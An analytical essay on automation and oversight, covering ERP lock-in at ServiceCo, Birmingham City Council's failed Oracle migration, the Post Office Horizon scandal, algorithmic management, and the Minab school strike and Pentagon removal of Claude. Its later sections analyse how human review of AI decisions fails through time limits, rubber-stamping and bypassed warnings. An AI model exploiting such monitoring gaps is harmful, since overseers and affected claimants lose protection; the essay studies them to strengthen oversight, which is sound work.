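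The supplier designs a standard version of each process, with settings that customers can adjust. If no setting fits, the organisation has to change either its process or the software. Changing the process can remove unwritten checks, such as a purchasing clerk's habit of phoning the school about an odd order. Changing the software (*customisation*) can preserve local habits, but programmers may have to repair the custom code whenever the supplier updates the product.

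### How a Dutch gas company committed itself to SAP

*Technical isomorphism at work* (Batenburg, Benders and van der Blonk, 2008) describes how a Dutch gas transport company, given the pseudonym ServiceCo, gradually had fewer options to choose from. The study is based on internal documents and on interviews with managers and users in 2002. ServiceCo had chosen ERP software from SAP, a German company that leads the market.

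Under a policy called "SAP unless", anyone who wanted new software first had to check whether SAP offered it. If SAP's version did not fit the way ServiceCo worked, ServiceCo would normally adapt to the software. Exceptions needed formal permission.

ServiceCo also set up an in-house centre of SAP experts. This saved money on consultants, and SAP charged customers with such a centre less for outside help. But SAP certified the centre, and ServiceCo could lose the certificate if it made too many support requests or too many changes to the standard software. The centre's staff, whose expertise was in SAP, also advised on future purchases. ServiceCo helped SAP develop a version of the software for utilities and worked with five other European gas companies to improve it.

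By the time ServiceCo installed later parts of the system, it had little freedom left to adapt them. It had adopted SAP's installation method, which began with SAP's templates and froze the design of each process early. SAP had to approve every modification and gave no help with problems caused by unreported ones. "You surrender to an ERP supplier, you hang yourself," one employee told the researchers. A consultant warned that ServiceCo was almost taking for granted that the software would meet its needs.

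Batenburg and colleagues call the result a "decision corridor", in which each choice further limits the next. This is close to the middle phase of path dependence, when options narrow but leaving is still possible. Each choice had a sensible reason, such as cheaper support or simpler maintenance. But ServiceCo never tried to leave SAP, and nobody tested whether another system would have served it better, so the study does not establish lock-in. It does explain how an organisation can become dependent on a supplier through its own purchasing policy and its staff's skills, whatever the contract allows.

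### Workarounds and false records

People still improvise when they use standard software. Boudreau and Robey (2005), in *Enacting Integrated Information Technology*, studied a large government agency after it installed an ERP system meant to transform its work. At first the staff avoided the system as much as they could. Later, influenced by project leaders, experienced users and colleagues, they learned to use it and began working around its constraints in ways nobody had intended.

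Unwritten practices therefore returned after standardisation, which suggests that redesign does not remove them permanently. Some of these workarounds act as checks by letting staff catch problems that the software would miss, while others let staff avoid a control.

Batenburg and colleagues give an example of the second kind from Le Loarne's research at Pechiney, a French metals company. SAP divided purchasing there into eight sub-processes and made buyers enter certain data before continuing to the next step. More than 70% of users said the system had significantly formalised their work. Some got round its checks by using each other's log-ins, and even their bosses'.

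A log from such a system could show that a manager approved a purchase the manager never saw. This workaround damages monitoring more than a missing record would, because an auditor who would question a missing approval may not question a false one.

### Whether ERP improves financial controls

Evidence from large companies is more favourable to ERP. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies in the United States to assess their financial controls and disclose serious weaknesses. Morris (2011), in *The Impact of Enterprise Resource Planning (ERP) Systems on the Effectiveness of Internal Controls over Financial Reporting*, used these disclosures to compare companies that had installed ERP between 1994 and 2003 with similar companies that had not. The ERP companies were less likely to report weaknesses, both in company-wide controls and in controls for particular accounts.

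Masli, Peters and colleagues (2010), in *Examining the Potential Benefits of Internal Control Monitoring Technology*, studied software that companies bought specifically to monitor their internal controls. Companies that installed it were less likely to have serious weaknesses in those controls, and their audit fees and audit delays rose less.

These results support the view that formalised work is easier to inspect, but neither study assigned software to companies at random. A well-run company may be more likely both to finish an ERP project and to have good controls. Companies also report only the weaknesses that somebody found. Suppose 20% of companies in each group have a serious weakness. If companies without ERP find three-quarters of these weaknesses, 15% will report one. If ERP makes weaknesses harder to spot and its users find only half, 10% will report one, and they will appear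 to have better controls even though serious weaknesses are equally common in both groups.

The more likely explanation is that ERP prevents some weaknesses, because automatic matching and enforced approvals are real controls. But the companies in both studies also had a legal duty to test their controls, and most had outside auditors who checked those controls. An organisation can buy the same kind of software and still launch it with controls missing, as Birmingham did.

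### Birmingham's move from SAP to Oracle

Birmingham City Council serves more than 1.1 million people and is the largest local authority in Europe. It had used SAP since the late 1990s and had customised it to fit its own processes. SAP was going to end support for the old version, so in 2019 the council decided to move to Oracle Fusion, an ERP system that runs on Oracle's computers. Software from the new supplier would do the work, so the move did not return it to people.

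The council originally planned to go live by February 2021, but it was short of people who knew the new software. In August 2019 it had ended its contract with Capita, the company that ran its IT, and taken on more than 300 Capita staff, but most were not Oracle specialists, according to Computer Weekly's *Auditor*, an article on a 2025 report by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton. The 2019 plan had a budget of £19 million and expected savings of £26.9 million. By March 2021, before the launch, the budget had risen to £39 million and the expected savings had fallen to £10.9 million.

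The council had meant to "adopt, not adapt", which meant changing its own processes to fit Oracle's standard ones. It then customised the software to match the way it already worked, including building its own tool for bank reconciliation. The council stopped changing the design only two weeks before the launch, according to Novaknown's *Birmingham's £128m Oracle Failure Lands on Residents, Not Suppliers* (2026).

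Oracle went live on 11 April 2022. *Value for money and accountability*, Brackley and Leaver's report for the Audit Reform Lab at the University of Sheffield, says the council did no dummy run and did not test the new system in parallel with the old one. Nobody had tested four core parts at all: the main accounts, the bills the council pays, the money it is owed, and bank reconciliation. Officials had received a "red" warning that the launch could lead to late payments, uncollected debts and wrong accounts.

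The bank reconciliation tool did not work. Staff could not trace tens of thousands of cash transactions to the accounts, including local tax payments, payments to suppliers and school budgets. The system produced more than 70,000 transaction errors, and the council assigned about £2 billion of transactions to the wrong place. The council also could not effectively collect overdue debts. Head teachers waited months to learn the size of their budgets, and bailiffs threatened some schools over unpaid bills, according to Schools Week's *Birmingham withdraws schools from £100m IT system*.

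The system also lacked controls against fraud. The council had set it up without segregation of duties and left the audit trail off for more than 18 months. Without that record of who changed what, investigators would have had trouble telling an honest mistake from theft.

Individual payments had gone wrong, and the council could also no longer monitor its overall spending. Its departments received no budget monitoring reports in 2022–23 or 2023–24, and the council could not produce auditable accounts. In February 2024 its chief financial officer, citing the auditors, reported that the council could not rely on even the most basic financial information from the system.

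Officers knew about the problems throughout 2022, but Grant Thornton could not find a report up to March 2023 that set them out clearly for the council's cabinet or any other committee, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Auditors highlight poor oversight and reporting at city council*. Progress reports played down the risks or put them in the detail, and officers either felt uncomfortable passing on bad news or found that it was unwelcome. As with Robodebt, people inside the organisation knew something was wrong long before those with authority over the system had a clear account of it.

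In September 2023 the council issued a notice that it could not balance its budget, which people often call bankruptcy. It blamed a £760 million bill for equal pay claims, a figure no auditor had checked. Brackley and Leaver think Oracle was the more likely cause. Grant Thornton concluded that Oracle contributed to the crisis but was not fundamental to it. Neither side is fully independent, because three trade unions commissioned Brackley and Leaver's Sheffield report, and the report criticises Grant Thornton's own work as the council's auditor. Grant Thornton (2024) called the report's account of its role inaccurate and misleading.

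### What the change cost

The published figures range from £19 million to more than £200 million because they count different things.

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| £19 million | The original budget in 2019 |
| £39 million | The revised budget in March 2021 |
| £128.1 million | Spending on both attempts to install Oracle, as reported in November 2026 |
| £144 million | The forecast for 2018–19 to 2027–28, including support for the faulty system while it was in use |
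| £216.5 million | Brackley and Leaver's estimate of project costs, abandoned savings and weaker tax collection up to April 2026 |

The £216.5 million figure is higher than the £128.1 million and £144 million figures mainly because it includes £69 million of savings that the council planned for 2023–24 and then wrote off. Brackley and Leaver attribute this loss to Oracle because managers could not monitor their budgets. Some of the savings might have failed anyway, since demand for care and temporary housing was rising, so £216.5 million may overstate what the software cost.

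Even the narrower figure of £128.1 million would have paid for the old SAP system, which cost £5.1 million a year, for about 25 years. Keeping it that long was not realistic because SAP was ending its own support. But Computer Weekly's *Birmingham City Council’s Oracle implementation explained* notes that other companies sell support for old SAP systems, possibly until 2035, so the council could have bought several years to prepare.

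### The knowledge that broke down

Brackley and Leaver write that many internal processes and "tacit knowledges" that staff had used to produce financial results broke down, leaving no simple way around the errors. Their claim applies the pessimists' argument to a real case, but they make it in one sentence and give no example of what staff had known.

Other evidence makes this plausible. Grant Thornton found high turnover among senior and operational staff. The council's revised business case listed the possible loss of "key resources and knowledge" among the project's risks (Birmingham City Council, 2025). After more than 20 years with a customised system, experienced staff had probably learned which figures to distrust and how to correct them. Much of that skill would have applied only to SAP, so the council could have lost useful knowledge even if every member of staff had stayed.

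The council had to hire large numbers of temporary staff to investigate and correct errors by hand, and in its 2024 financial report it set aside £5.3 million for support and manual work on the system. The software stayed in use while these workers corrected its output, and they had no reliable set of accounts to check it against.

### Where the relaunch stands

The council decided to install Oracle again, this time with Oracle's standard processes, rather than go back to SAP. It also decided to take schools off the system. It bought separate software for bank reconciliation, according to The Stack's *Cost of Birmingham's botched SAP to Oracle migration continues to balloon*.

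In January 2026 the auditors still had doubts about the data that Birmingham City Council planned to move into the rebuilt system. Computer Weekly's *Birmingham Oracle project* reports that a Grant Thornton consultant discussed a 5% chance of the council abandoning the project and considered that chance low. More than 100 people were working on the project full time. Some were permanent staff whose normal jobs were being covered by agency workers, so the council was paying twice for the same expertise.

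The council postponed the launch from April to July 2026. *Councillor slams 'lack of respect' over delay* (Brock, 2026) quotes a cabinet member who said the decision rested on "evidence of readiness, not optimism or momentum". In March, the council's finance director said the old installation was by then producing reliable information despite its "fragilities". Four years of repairs had apparently made the faulty system usable before its replacement was ready.

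The rebuilt system went live in August 2026, more than four years after the first launch. In papers for the council's audit committee that November, the programme director, Philip Macpherson, reported no "showstopper" faults, according to Novaknown. His report is encouraging about the launch but does not establish that the controls work. An audit of the 2027–28 accounts, the first annual accounts to come entirely from the rebuilt system, would be better evidence.

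### Standardisation, customisation and management

Birmingham is a weak example of harm from standardised work, because the council tried to adapt standard software to its old processes instead of standardising them. The most serious failure was in a part it had specially commissioned. The council later blamed "lack of process redesign", along with faulty configuration, too little testing and poor preparation of staff.

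Poor management explains much of the rest. The ERP system did not require the council to launch without testing the main accounts or to leave out the audit trail. The suppliers were also at fault, since they approved the launch and, according to Computing's *Catastrophic Birmingham City Council Oracle Fusion deployment went live*, did not raise warnings. Grant Thornton thought senior officers and suppliers may have been reluctant to challenge progress because they wanted to avoid further delay and protect their reputations.

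Integration probably made the consequences worse. Because one system handled so much of the council's money, a failure to match bank payments affected taxpayers, suppliers and schools at once. Separate systems would also have had faults, but a fault in one would have been less likely to disrupt the others.

Earlier customisation also made SAP harder to leave. Over two decades, the council had shaped its software around its habits, and staff had grown used to a system that no supplier sold as standard. To move to Oracle, the council had to either give up those habits or pay to customise the new software to fit them.

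Other councils have done better with the same supplier. A spokesperson quoted by Computer Weekly said that councils install finance systems every year without failing on Birmingham's scale. East Sussex County Council's *Audit Committee Oracle Subgroup* (2026) records that the council introduced Oracle in phases and that its finance team received the first part well. The Vale of Glamorgan, in Wales, delayed its launch when problems appeared. According to Vale of Glamorgan Council's *Oracle Fusion Implementation*, it ran payroll on the old and new systems side by side, which meant bringing in scarce specialists at high cost and extending the old system's licence.

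A parallel run costs money whether or not it finds anything, but the invented benefits office suggests how it can help catch errors while they are still easy to reverse. Keeping 48 caseworkers for one extra month, at €50,000 a year each, costs €200,000. During that month, all 60 caseworkers still decide 10,000 claims. The AI system also decides 9,000 of them, but its decisions don't take effect. If the system gets one claim in 200 wrong, all from the same unusual kind of household, it will make 45 mistakes. As long as the caseworkers decide those claims correctly, anyone who reviews the disagreements has a good chance of noticing the pattern. The office can then cancel the change without hiring anyone, because it still has its staff.

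### The Post Office and Horizon

Birmingham spent four years repairing and replacing a system that failed openly. The British Post Office kept Horizon, its branch accounting system, for much longer, and for many of those years it denied that Horizon was at fault. ICL, later part of Fujitsu, built Horizon, and the Post Office began installing it in branches in 1999. Horizon also replaced local record-keeping with central software and standard procedures, though it is not a full ERP system.

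When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office usually held the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, responsible for it. Subpostmasters could see that the cash did not match the figure on the screen, but often lacked the information to find out why. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon data.

In December 2019 the High Court ruled, in *Bates v Post Office*, that bugs in the Post Office's Horizon accounting software could create false shortfalls and had done so. The court also found that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied. Horizon produced plenty of records, but they misled investigators because the Post Office treated them as proof and the people who questioned them as suspects. Detailed records improve monitoring only if an organisation accepts that they could be wrong.

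The Post Office had already tried to leave Horizon. In the mid-2010s it hired IBM to build a replacement, then abandoned the project. In 2021 it announced that it would build its own system and hoped to stop relying on Fujitsu by 2025. The estimated cost rose from £180 million to as much as £1.1 billion. The Post Office extended Fujitsu's contract, and in 2025 it began looking for outside suppliers for a replacement. More than five years after the judgment, its branches still depended on Horizon.

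This looks like lock-in, because the Post Office wanted to leave and could not do so at an acceptable cost. Thousands of branches needed a working system every day for banking, bills and post, so the Post Office could not simply switch it off. But the court had found the version in use by 2019 much more reliable than the earlier ones, so keeping it during a careful replacement was easier to defend than the years of refusing to investigate the earlier faults. If the Post Office had acknowledged those faults sooner, it could have stopped trusting the system, and stopped prosecuting people, long before it had new software.

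### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

The ERP cases are most useful for understanding problems with the staff and data around the software, which don't depend on how the software makes decisions. Like ServiceCo, an office that uses AI can train its experts in one supplier's product and then ask those experts whether to keep buying it. Like Birmingham, it may discover during a move to a new system that its data is unreliable and that the staff who could help already have full-time jobs.

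ERP is a poorer guide to how AI will fail. Because ERP follows fixed rules, someone who repeats a transaction under the same conditions should get the same result and can eventually trace a mistake to a setting, code or bad data. A language model's answers can vary, so testers need to run many cases several times each, and repeat the tests when the supplier changes the model.

The mistakes may also be harder to see. Suppose a council receives 10,000 tax payments with garbled reference numbers. Ordinary software that cannot match them would leave all 10,000 unassigned, which staff would be likely to notice. An AI system could compare names, amounts and dates and assign every payment to the most likely household. If it is right 98% of the time, it saves a lot of work, but 200 payments go to the wrong accounts. The total still agrees with the bank statement, so reconciliation will not reveal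 the errors. The council would have to tell the AI system to leave doubtful payments unmatched, or check a sample against evidence from the payers.

Changing suppliers may be easier with AI than with ERP. Custom code written for SAP will not run on Oracle, but an office can give another model the same written instructions and compare its decisions on old claims with the earlier ones. The new model may interpret some instructions differently, but the office can find many of those differences before it switches. Returning to human work is a different problem, and Birmingham offers little evidence about it, because the council moved from one computer system to another and never tried to run its finances without one.

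AI can also help with the migration itself. In October 2026 Oracle released a registry of machine-readable instructions for setting up Fusion, the product that Birmingham uses. *Oracle launches AI registry for Fusion application setup* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that AI agents can use the registry to plan, carry out and test the configuration. This describes the registry's intended use, not a saving that customers have measured. Still, agents can already do long software tasks, and much of an ERP migration is such work, including cleaning data, writing tests and documenting old code.

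In Birmingham, AI agents could have tested the four core parts before the launch and compared thousands of old transactions with the new system's results. But experienced finance staff would still have had to judge which of the old results were right, unless someone had already recorded those judgements. More test results might not have stopped the launch either, since the council went ahead despite a red warning.

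## How well people can monitor work directed or done by algorithms

ERP software mostly left managers to decide who did which job and how well it was done. Many employers now leave some of these decisions to software, which changes what managers can find out about their workers and what anyone can find out about how decisions are made.

### Directing, evaluating and disciplining workers

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews research on how employers use algorithms to control workers. It groups the methods under three things managers have always done.

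| Manager's task | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directing | Restricts what workers can see or choose, and recommends what to do | A driver learns a passenger's destination only after accepting the trip |
| Evaluating | Records the work in detail and rates it | A warehouse scanner times each item a worker picks |
| Disciplining | Replaces workers who score badly and rewards those who score well | A delivery platform closes one courier's account and offers another the best shifts |

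Kellogg and colleagues argue that algorithms control work more comprehensively and quickly than foremen and rulebooks did, and that workers find them harder to understand. A foreman who walked round a warehouse twice a day missed most of what happened, but could tell a packer what to do differently. A scanner lets the employer time every item, but the packer may see a score fall without knowing why. Some employers keep their scoring secret so that workers can't game it. Machine learning can also produce scores that its developers struggle to explain.

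Suppose software in the benefits office assigns the 12,000 hard claims and ranks the 12 caseworkers by how many they close. One caseworker mostly receives claims that take an hour and closes 1,500 a year. Another mostly receives claims that take two hours and closes 750. The manager can see that the second caseworker closes half as many claims, but can't see why without the allocation records. The ranking gives the manager more information about each caseworker, but the manager may still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

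A ranking can also discourage unwritten checks. Before the redesign, a caseworker decided 2,000 claims a year at 45 minutes each. If a clerk makes 100 phone calls a year about odd forms, at 15 minutes a call, the calls take 25 hours, enough time to decide 33 claims. The ranking counts the 33 missing claims but not the mistakes the calls prevented. If the clerk's job depends on the ranking, the calls may stop even though no one has forbidden them.

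The same records could help workers if they had access to them. The slower caseworker, for example, could use the allocation log to prove that their claims were harder. Kellogg and colleagues describe workers who compare notes in online forums or go to court to challenge the algorithms that manage them. European rules on platform work now address some of these problems. The review by Kellogg and colleagues predates current language models, so it is better evidence about what employers do with detailed records than about how well today's systems judge work.

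### What managers told the OECD

*Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports the results of an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) survey of managers at more than 6,000 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. About 90% of the US firms used at least one algorithmic management tool, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. The survey counted any software that automates part of a manager's job, so these figures don't mean that AI runs most workplaces.

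Managers often thought the tools improved their decisions, but 28% were concerned that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% that they could not easily follow the tools' logic. Either problem makes a decision hard to contest, because a worker who disputes a score needs someone to explain it and someone with the power to change it. A manager who cannot follow the tool may be unable to do either.

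The survey reports the views of managers but not of the workers they manage. Some managers who raised no concern about a tool's logic may also have misunderstood it, like the manager in the example who reads the ranking as a measure of effort. But a manager may not need to follow every calculation in a program that only draws up the holiday rota.

### Green's objection to mandatory oversight

When an algorithm makes or recommends decisions about the public, governments often require a person to oversee it. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restrict decisions made without human involvement, some stress that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and some require human involvement to be meaningful.

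Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies require. They defer to bad recommendations and override good ones, as many of the bail judges and hiring managers did. Requiring oversight can make matters worse, because it gives a government a reason to adopt an algorithm it could not otherwise defend. It also moves the blame for a mistake from the people who chose or built the algorithm to the official who approved its output.

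For example, the ministry in charge of the benefits office wants AI to refuse claims, and critics object that it will refuse some valid ones. The critics drop their objection when the ministry promises that no claim will be refused without a caseworker's approval. If the caseworkers then approve almost every refusal, the promise has won support for the system without protecting many claimants.

Green would make an agency justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case before the agency could go ahead. The Allegheny call workers often made up for faulty scores, which is evidence that oversight can work, and a county could cite such results under Green's proposal. If the existing human process is poor, the proposal would leave people subject to it while the agency collected its evidence.

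### Competence, time, information and authority

Wu and colleagues write that oversight is meaningful only when reviewers have the competence, time, information and authority to understand a system, challenge it and override it. People in the earlier cases often lacked one of these. Colleen Taylor understood what was wrong with Robodebt and had seen the evidence, but had no authority to stop it. Subpostmasters could not get the information they needed to explain a shortfall in Horizon. The Allegheny call workers, by contrast, had the knowledge, the records and the authority to depart from a score.

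*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity, so an organisation has to assign it to particular people and train them for it. The clerk's phone call about the round sums does not count as oversight under this definition. An institution could therefore appoint a reviewer for every stage of its work and still lose its unwritten checks, and the loss would not appear on any chart of oversight duties.

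Their framework also separates oversight of single outputs from oversight of a system over time, and adds a third layer for enforcing rules and contracts. In a hospital, for example, a compliance officer might use patients' reports to insist that developers retrain a model.

Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. Their framework came out of a research seminar and draws on earlier studies. They have not tested whether organisations that follow it catch more mistakes.

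### How long 12 caseworkers would have for each decision

Suppose a new rule requires the 12 caseworkers in the benefits office to approve all 108,000 AI decisions. Together they work about 18,000 hours a year, or 1,500 hours each. The 12,000 hard claims already take up all of that time, at 90 minutes each, so any time spent on approvals would have to be taken from the hard claims.

| Working time spent on approvals | Minutes per AI decision | Minutes per hard claim |
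|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90 |
| A tenth | 1 | 81 |
| Half | 5 | 45 |
| All | 10 | 0 |

Even if the caseworkers stopped working on the hard claims, they would have 10 minutes for each approval, compared with 45 minutes per claim before the redesign. Five minutes would be just enough to read a 1,000-word log, leaving no time to open a document or think about it.

A careful review might take 20 minutes. Reviewing 108,000 decisions a year would then take 36,000 hours, or 24 more caseworkers. At €50,000 each, they would cost €1.2 million, half of what the office saved by letting 48 people go. Wu and colleagues want organisations to count this kind of work, along with handling exceptions and repairing mistakes, before they call a redesign a success.

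The office could save time by having AI summarise each decision for the reviewer, but Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that AI can turn a weakly supported conclusion into a polished document that omits the original doubt. They recommend displaying the exact passages that support a conclusion alongside any conflicting evidence. This would shorten the search for evidence, though a caseworker would still need time to weigh it.

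Time is also only one of the four conditions. Suppose the AI system makes 3,240 mistakes a year. The caseworkers read half the decisions properly and recognise 80% of the mistakes among them. They have the documents to prove 70% of those, and supervisors accept 90% of the corrections. If these chances are independent, the share of mistakes that the office corrects is

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 25%.

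About 816 mistakes are corrected and 2,424 remain. Doubling the reading time would double the corrections, but half the mistakes would still get through because there are so many weak points in a row.

### Approvals that nobody can tell apart

A caseworker who approved all these decisions without opening a file would be right 97% of the time. A careful colleague would have a similar approval rate, so a manager could not use it to tell whether the caseworker was reading the files.

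Kasneci and Kasneci use "calibration debt" to mean the gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should. It grows as people get used to a system that usually works, and a rare serious failure may come too late to correct their habits. As a remedy, they suggest that reviewers explain important decisions in their own words. Their paper is a perspective on existing research and has no new data on how much this would help. Spending even one minute writing an explanation for every decision would take the benefits office 1,800 hours a year.

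The office might learn more by using those 1,800 hours to check a random sample. At 45 minutes each, caseworkers could decide 2,400 claims without first seeing the AI's answer. Wu and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers do the initial coding of survey answers themselves, because seeing a machine's version first can influence them. If the system mishandles one claim in 200, the sample would contain about 12 of them. Caseworkers who knew how to decide the claims correctly would have a reasonable chance of spotting what those 12 households had in common.

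Checking a sample of decisions does little for claimants outside the sample unless the office finds the cause of a mistake and reopens the other files. The office might also review every decision that could do the most harm, such as stopping a family's only income.

Reviewers also need practice at recognising mistakes. Wu and colleagues argue that organisations must give them enough real review work, and enough exposure to AI failures, to maintain this skill. In the sample, each caseworker would decide 200 claims a year. The AI would get about six of those wrong at an error rate of 3%, but only one if a better model cut the rate to 0.5%. The improvement would help claimants but leave caseworkers with little experience of the AI's errors. The office could add old claims with known mistakes to the sample and measure how many the caseworkers find.

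### Two outages and the review of changes

Even a well-tested system can fail after someone changes it. Roda's *When nobody checks the work* describes two large failures in November 2026, both of which followed ordinary technical changes that large organisations have long had procedures for reviewing. No official has linked either failure to AI, and Microsoft has said that AI agents did not cause the one that affected its services.

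On 12 November, Microsoft's cloud office services went down worldwide for about a day. According to the company's early explanation, an upgrade to network capacity had introduced a fault that had no effect until a later network change exposed it. A reviewer who looked only at the later change might have found nothing wrong.

Reviewing changes one at a time becomes less adequate as they accumulate, because they can interact. A system with 100 recent changes has 4,950 pairs that might interact, and one with 300 has 44,850. If AI lets engineers make three times as many changes, the number of pairs rises about ninefold. Most pairs will never interact, and automated tests can cover many of those that might, but a company that triples both its changes and its reviewers may still fall behind in checking for interactions.

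On 13 November, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departing flights nationwide for more than four hours. A contractor was replacing copper lines with fibre at a remote site when a router began flooding other routers in the air traffic control network. Three days earlier, the FAA had expanded an AI system for planning air traffic to the whole country. Someone who knew only the dates might easily have blamed the AI system, so an institution that uses AI needs records good enough to rule it out as a cause.

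The FAA's backup communications were not independent, because they ran on the same network as the main ones. Wu and colleagues' definition of human control includes the ability to keep working during an outage. The benefits office would not meet that definition if it kept the caseworkers' manual only on the system that had stopped working.

Roda argues that AI tools can produce or apply software changes faster than people can check them. The November outages, which nobody blames on AI, support only the more modest claim that existing safeguards can miss a dangerous change. They provide no evidence about whether AI makes such failures more common.

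### The strike on a school in Minab

A missile strike in Iran has caused a much sharper dispute about whether AI weakened human review. On 28 February 2026, the first day of a US air campaign, American forces hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) puts the death toll at 157 or more, including 120 schoolchildren. Iranian state media gave a total of 182.

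The US military had listed the Minab school building as part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Within two weeks of the strike, a preliminary investigation had found the United States at fault, and The Washington Post (2026) reported that the strike probably resulted from an intelligence error on the target list. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in October that the Pentagon would not publish its full findings until after 3 November at the earliest. Public accounts therefore rely largely on anonymous officials and former staff.

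The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the Los Angeles Times, says an analyst had noticed years earlier that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. But nobody had connected that tool to the official database the military uses to develop targets, and the information never reached commanders. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late.

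*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) relies on former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who describe the base as a fixed target that people had probably put on a list long before the war. The military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. On this account, analysts missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite pictures, and missed or failed to record public information about the school. Albergotti thinks AI probably wouldn't have made this mistake, since even an internet search could have found the school.

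That is plausible, but a correct answer from AI would still have had to reach the target database. The analyst's correct observation did not.

Woodcock and Dorsey accept that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence. They blame AI systems for turning old information into decisions quickly, with fewer chances for anyone to check it. In their view, people use the delays that these systems remove to verify facts and consider the law. They cite reports that US forces struck about 5,000 targets in the first 96 hours, an average of one every 69 seconds. This figure does not measure how long anyone spent on a target, because many people worked at once and some targets had been on lists for years.

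Officials have confirmed that AI played a large part in the wider campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, an AI-powered program, to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. The available accounts do not establish whether Maven identified the building in Minab as a target.

There is better evidence that commanders were in a hurry. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that sources told CNN senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether anyone used the military's optional procedure for checking the intelligence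 behind a target.

The two readings agree about the old data but differ over why nobody corrected it in time. The speed of the campaign cannot explain why the entry stayed wrong for more than six years after the analyst's note became available, but it could explain why commanders did not check before the strike. Woodcock and Dorsey have identified an important cause if commanders ignored the warnings because software was producing targets faster than staff could vet them, but AI explains little if commanders would have ignored the warnings with slower tools too.

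Staff shortages may also have mattered. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's main AI programme, told the Los Angeles Times that as early as 2017 it was hard to find people for targeting work. A shortage that predated the campaign would have worsened once AI increased the number of targets. Albergotti also worries that reviewers will be unable to keep up with AI, or will approve targets under pressure without time to check for civilians.

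Whether anyone could have prevented the strike matters more to the victims than how blame is divided between people and software. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. Someone had noticed the problem and written it down, but this did not affect the decision. In July, Kaine (2026), a US senator, asked the defence secretary what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and what happens next.

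Some targeting experts want to connect the databases and have AI compare targets with public maps, so that people can investigate discrepancies. This would be a good use of AI for monitoring, and it could have flagged the school. It would not help if commanders bypassed the new alerts as they reportedly bypassed the old warnings.

The military may also have limited what it learned afterwards. Cohen's sources said by early July nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. But the sources said only a handful of officers could see what the investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders were still choosing targets in Iran and could have used that information to avoid another mistake.

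## What happened when institutions tried to reverse automation

US forces chose targets in Iran with the help of Maven, a program that ran partly on Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic. On 27 February 2026, the day before the campaign began, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to stop using Anthropic's products, so the military had to replace the model while using it in a war.

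Removing Claude meant changing suppliers, because the Pentagon wanted other companies' AI to do the same work. Institutions have much less experience returning automated work to people. One of the few detailed studies follows an accounting department that did so almost by accident.

### The order to remove Claude

In a dispute over contract terms with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted to restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes". Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reports that Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand over its services to another provider. In early March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk.

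The military had come to depend on Claude quickly. Anthropic cleared the security requirements for classified networks in late 2024, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, and Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on them until shortly before the order. Mathews (2026) reports that the Pentagon mainly used it through software from Palantir, the data analytics company that makes Maven. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) describes defence leaders suddenly realising how indispensable Anthropic had become.

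Most of what is known about the replacement comes from people with an interest in how it looks.

| Who | When | What they said | Their interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Saunders, head of RunSafe Security | Early in the phase-out | Certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months | His company is a government contractor, and he helped the military adopt chatbots |
| Unnamed staff and IT contractors | Early in the phase-out | The change was wasteful, and Claude was better than the alternatives | Many had built their work around Claude |
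| Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief | 10 September | About 90% of the move was complete | He had led the negotiations with Anthropic |
| Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer | 11 October | The Pentagon had replaced Claude with no operational impact | Palantir sells Maven, and customers like being able to switch models |

### How long the replacement took

Software needs security approval before the military can run it on a classified network. Saunders gave Reuters his estimate of 12 to 18 months, and Air Force Times carried the report. Michael's 90% figure appears in Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Michael expected to finish by the end of September, about a month after Hegseth's six months ran out.

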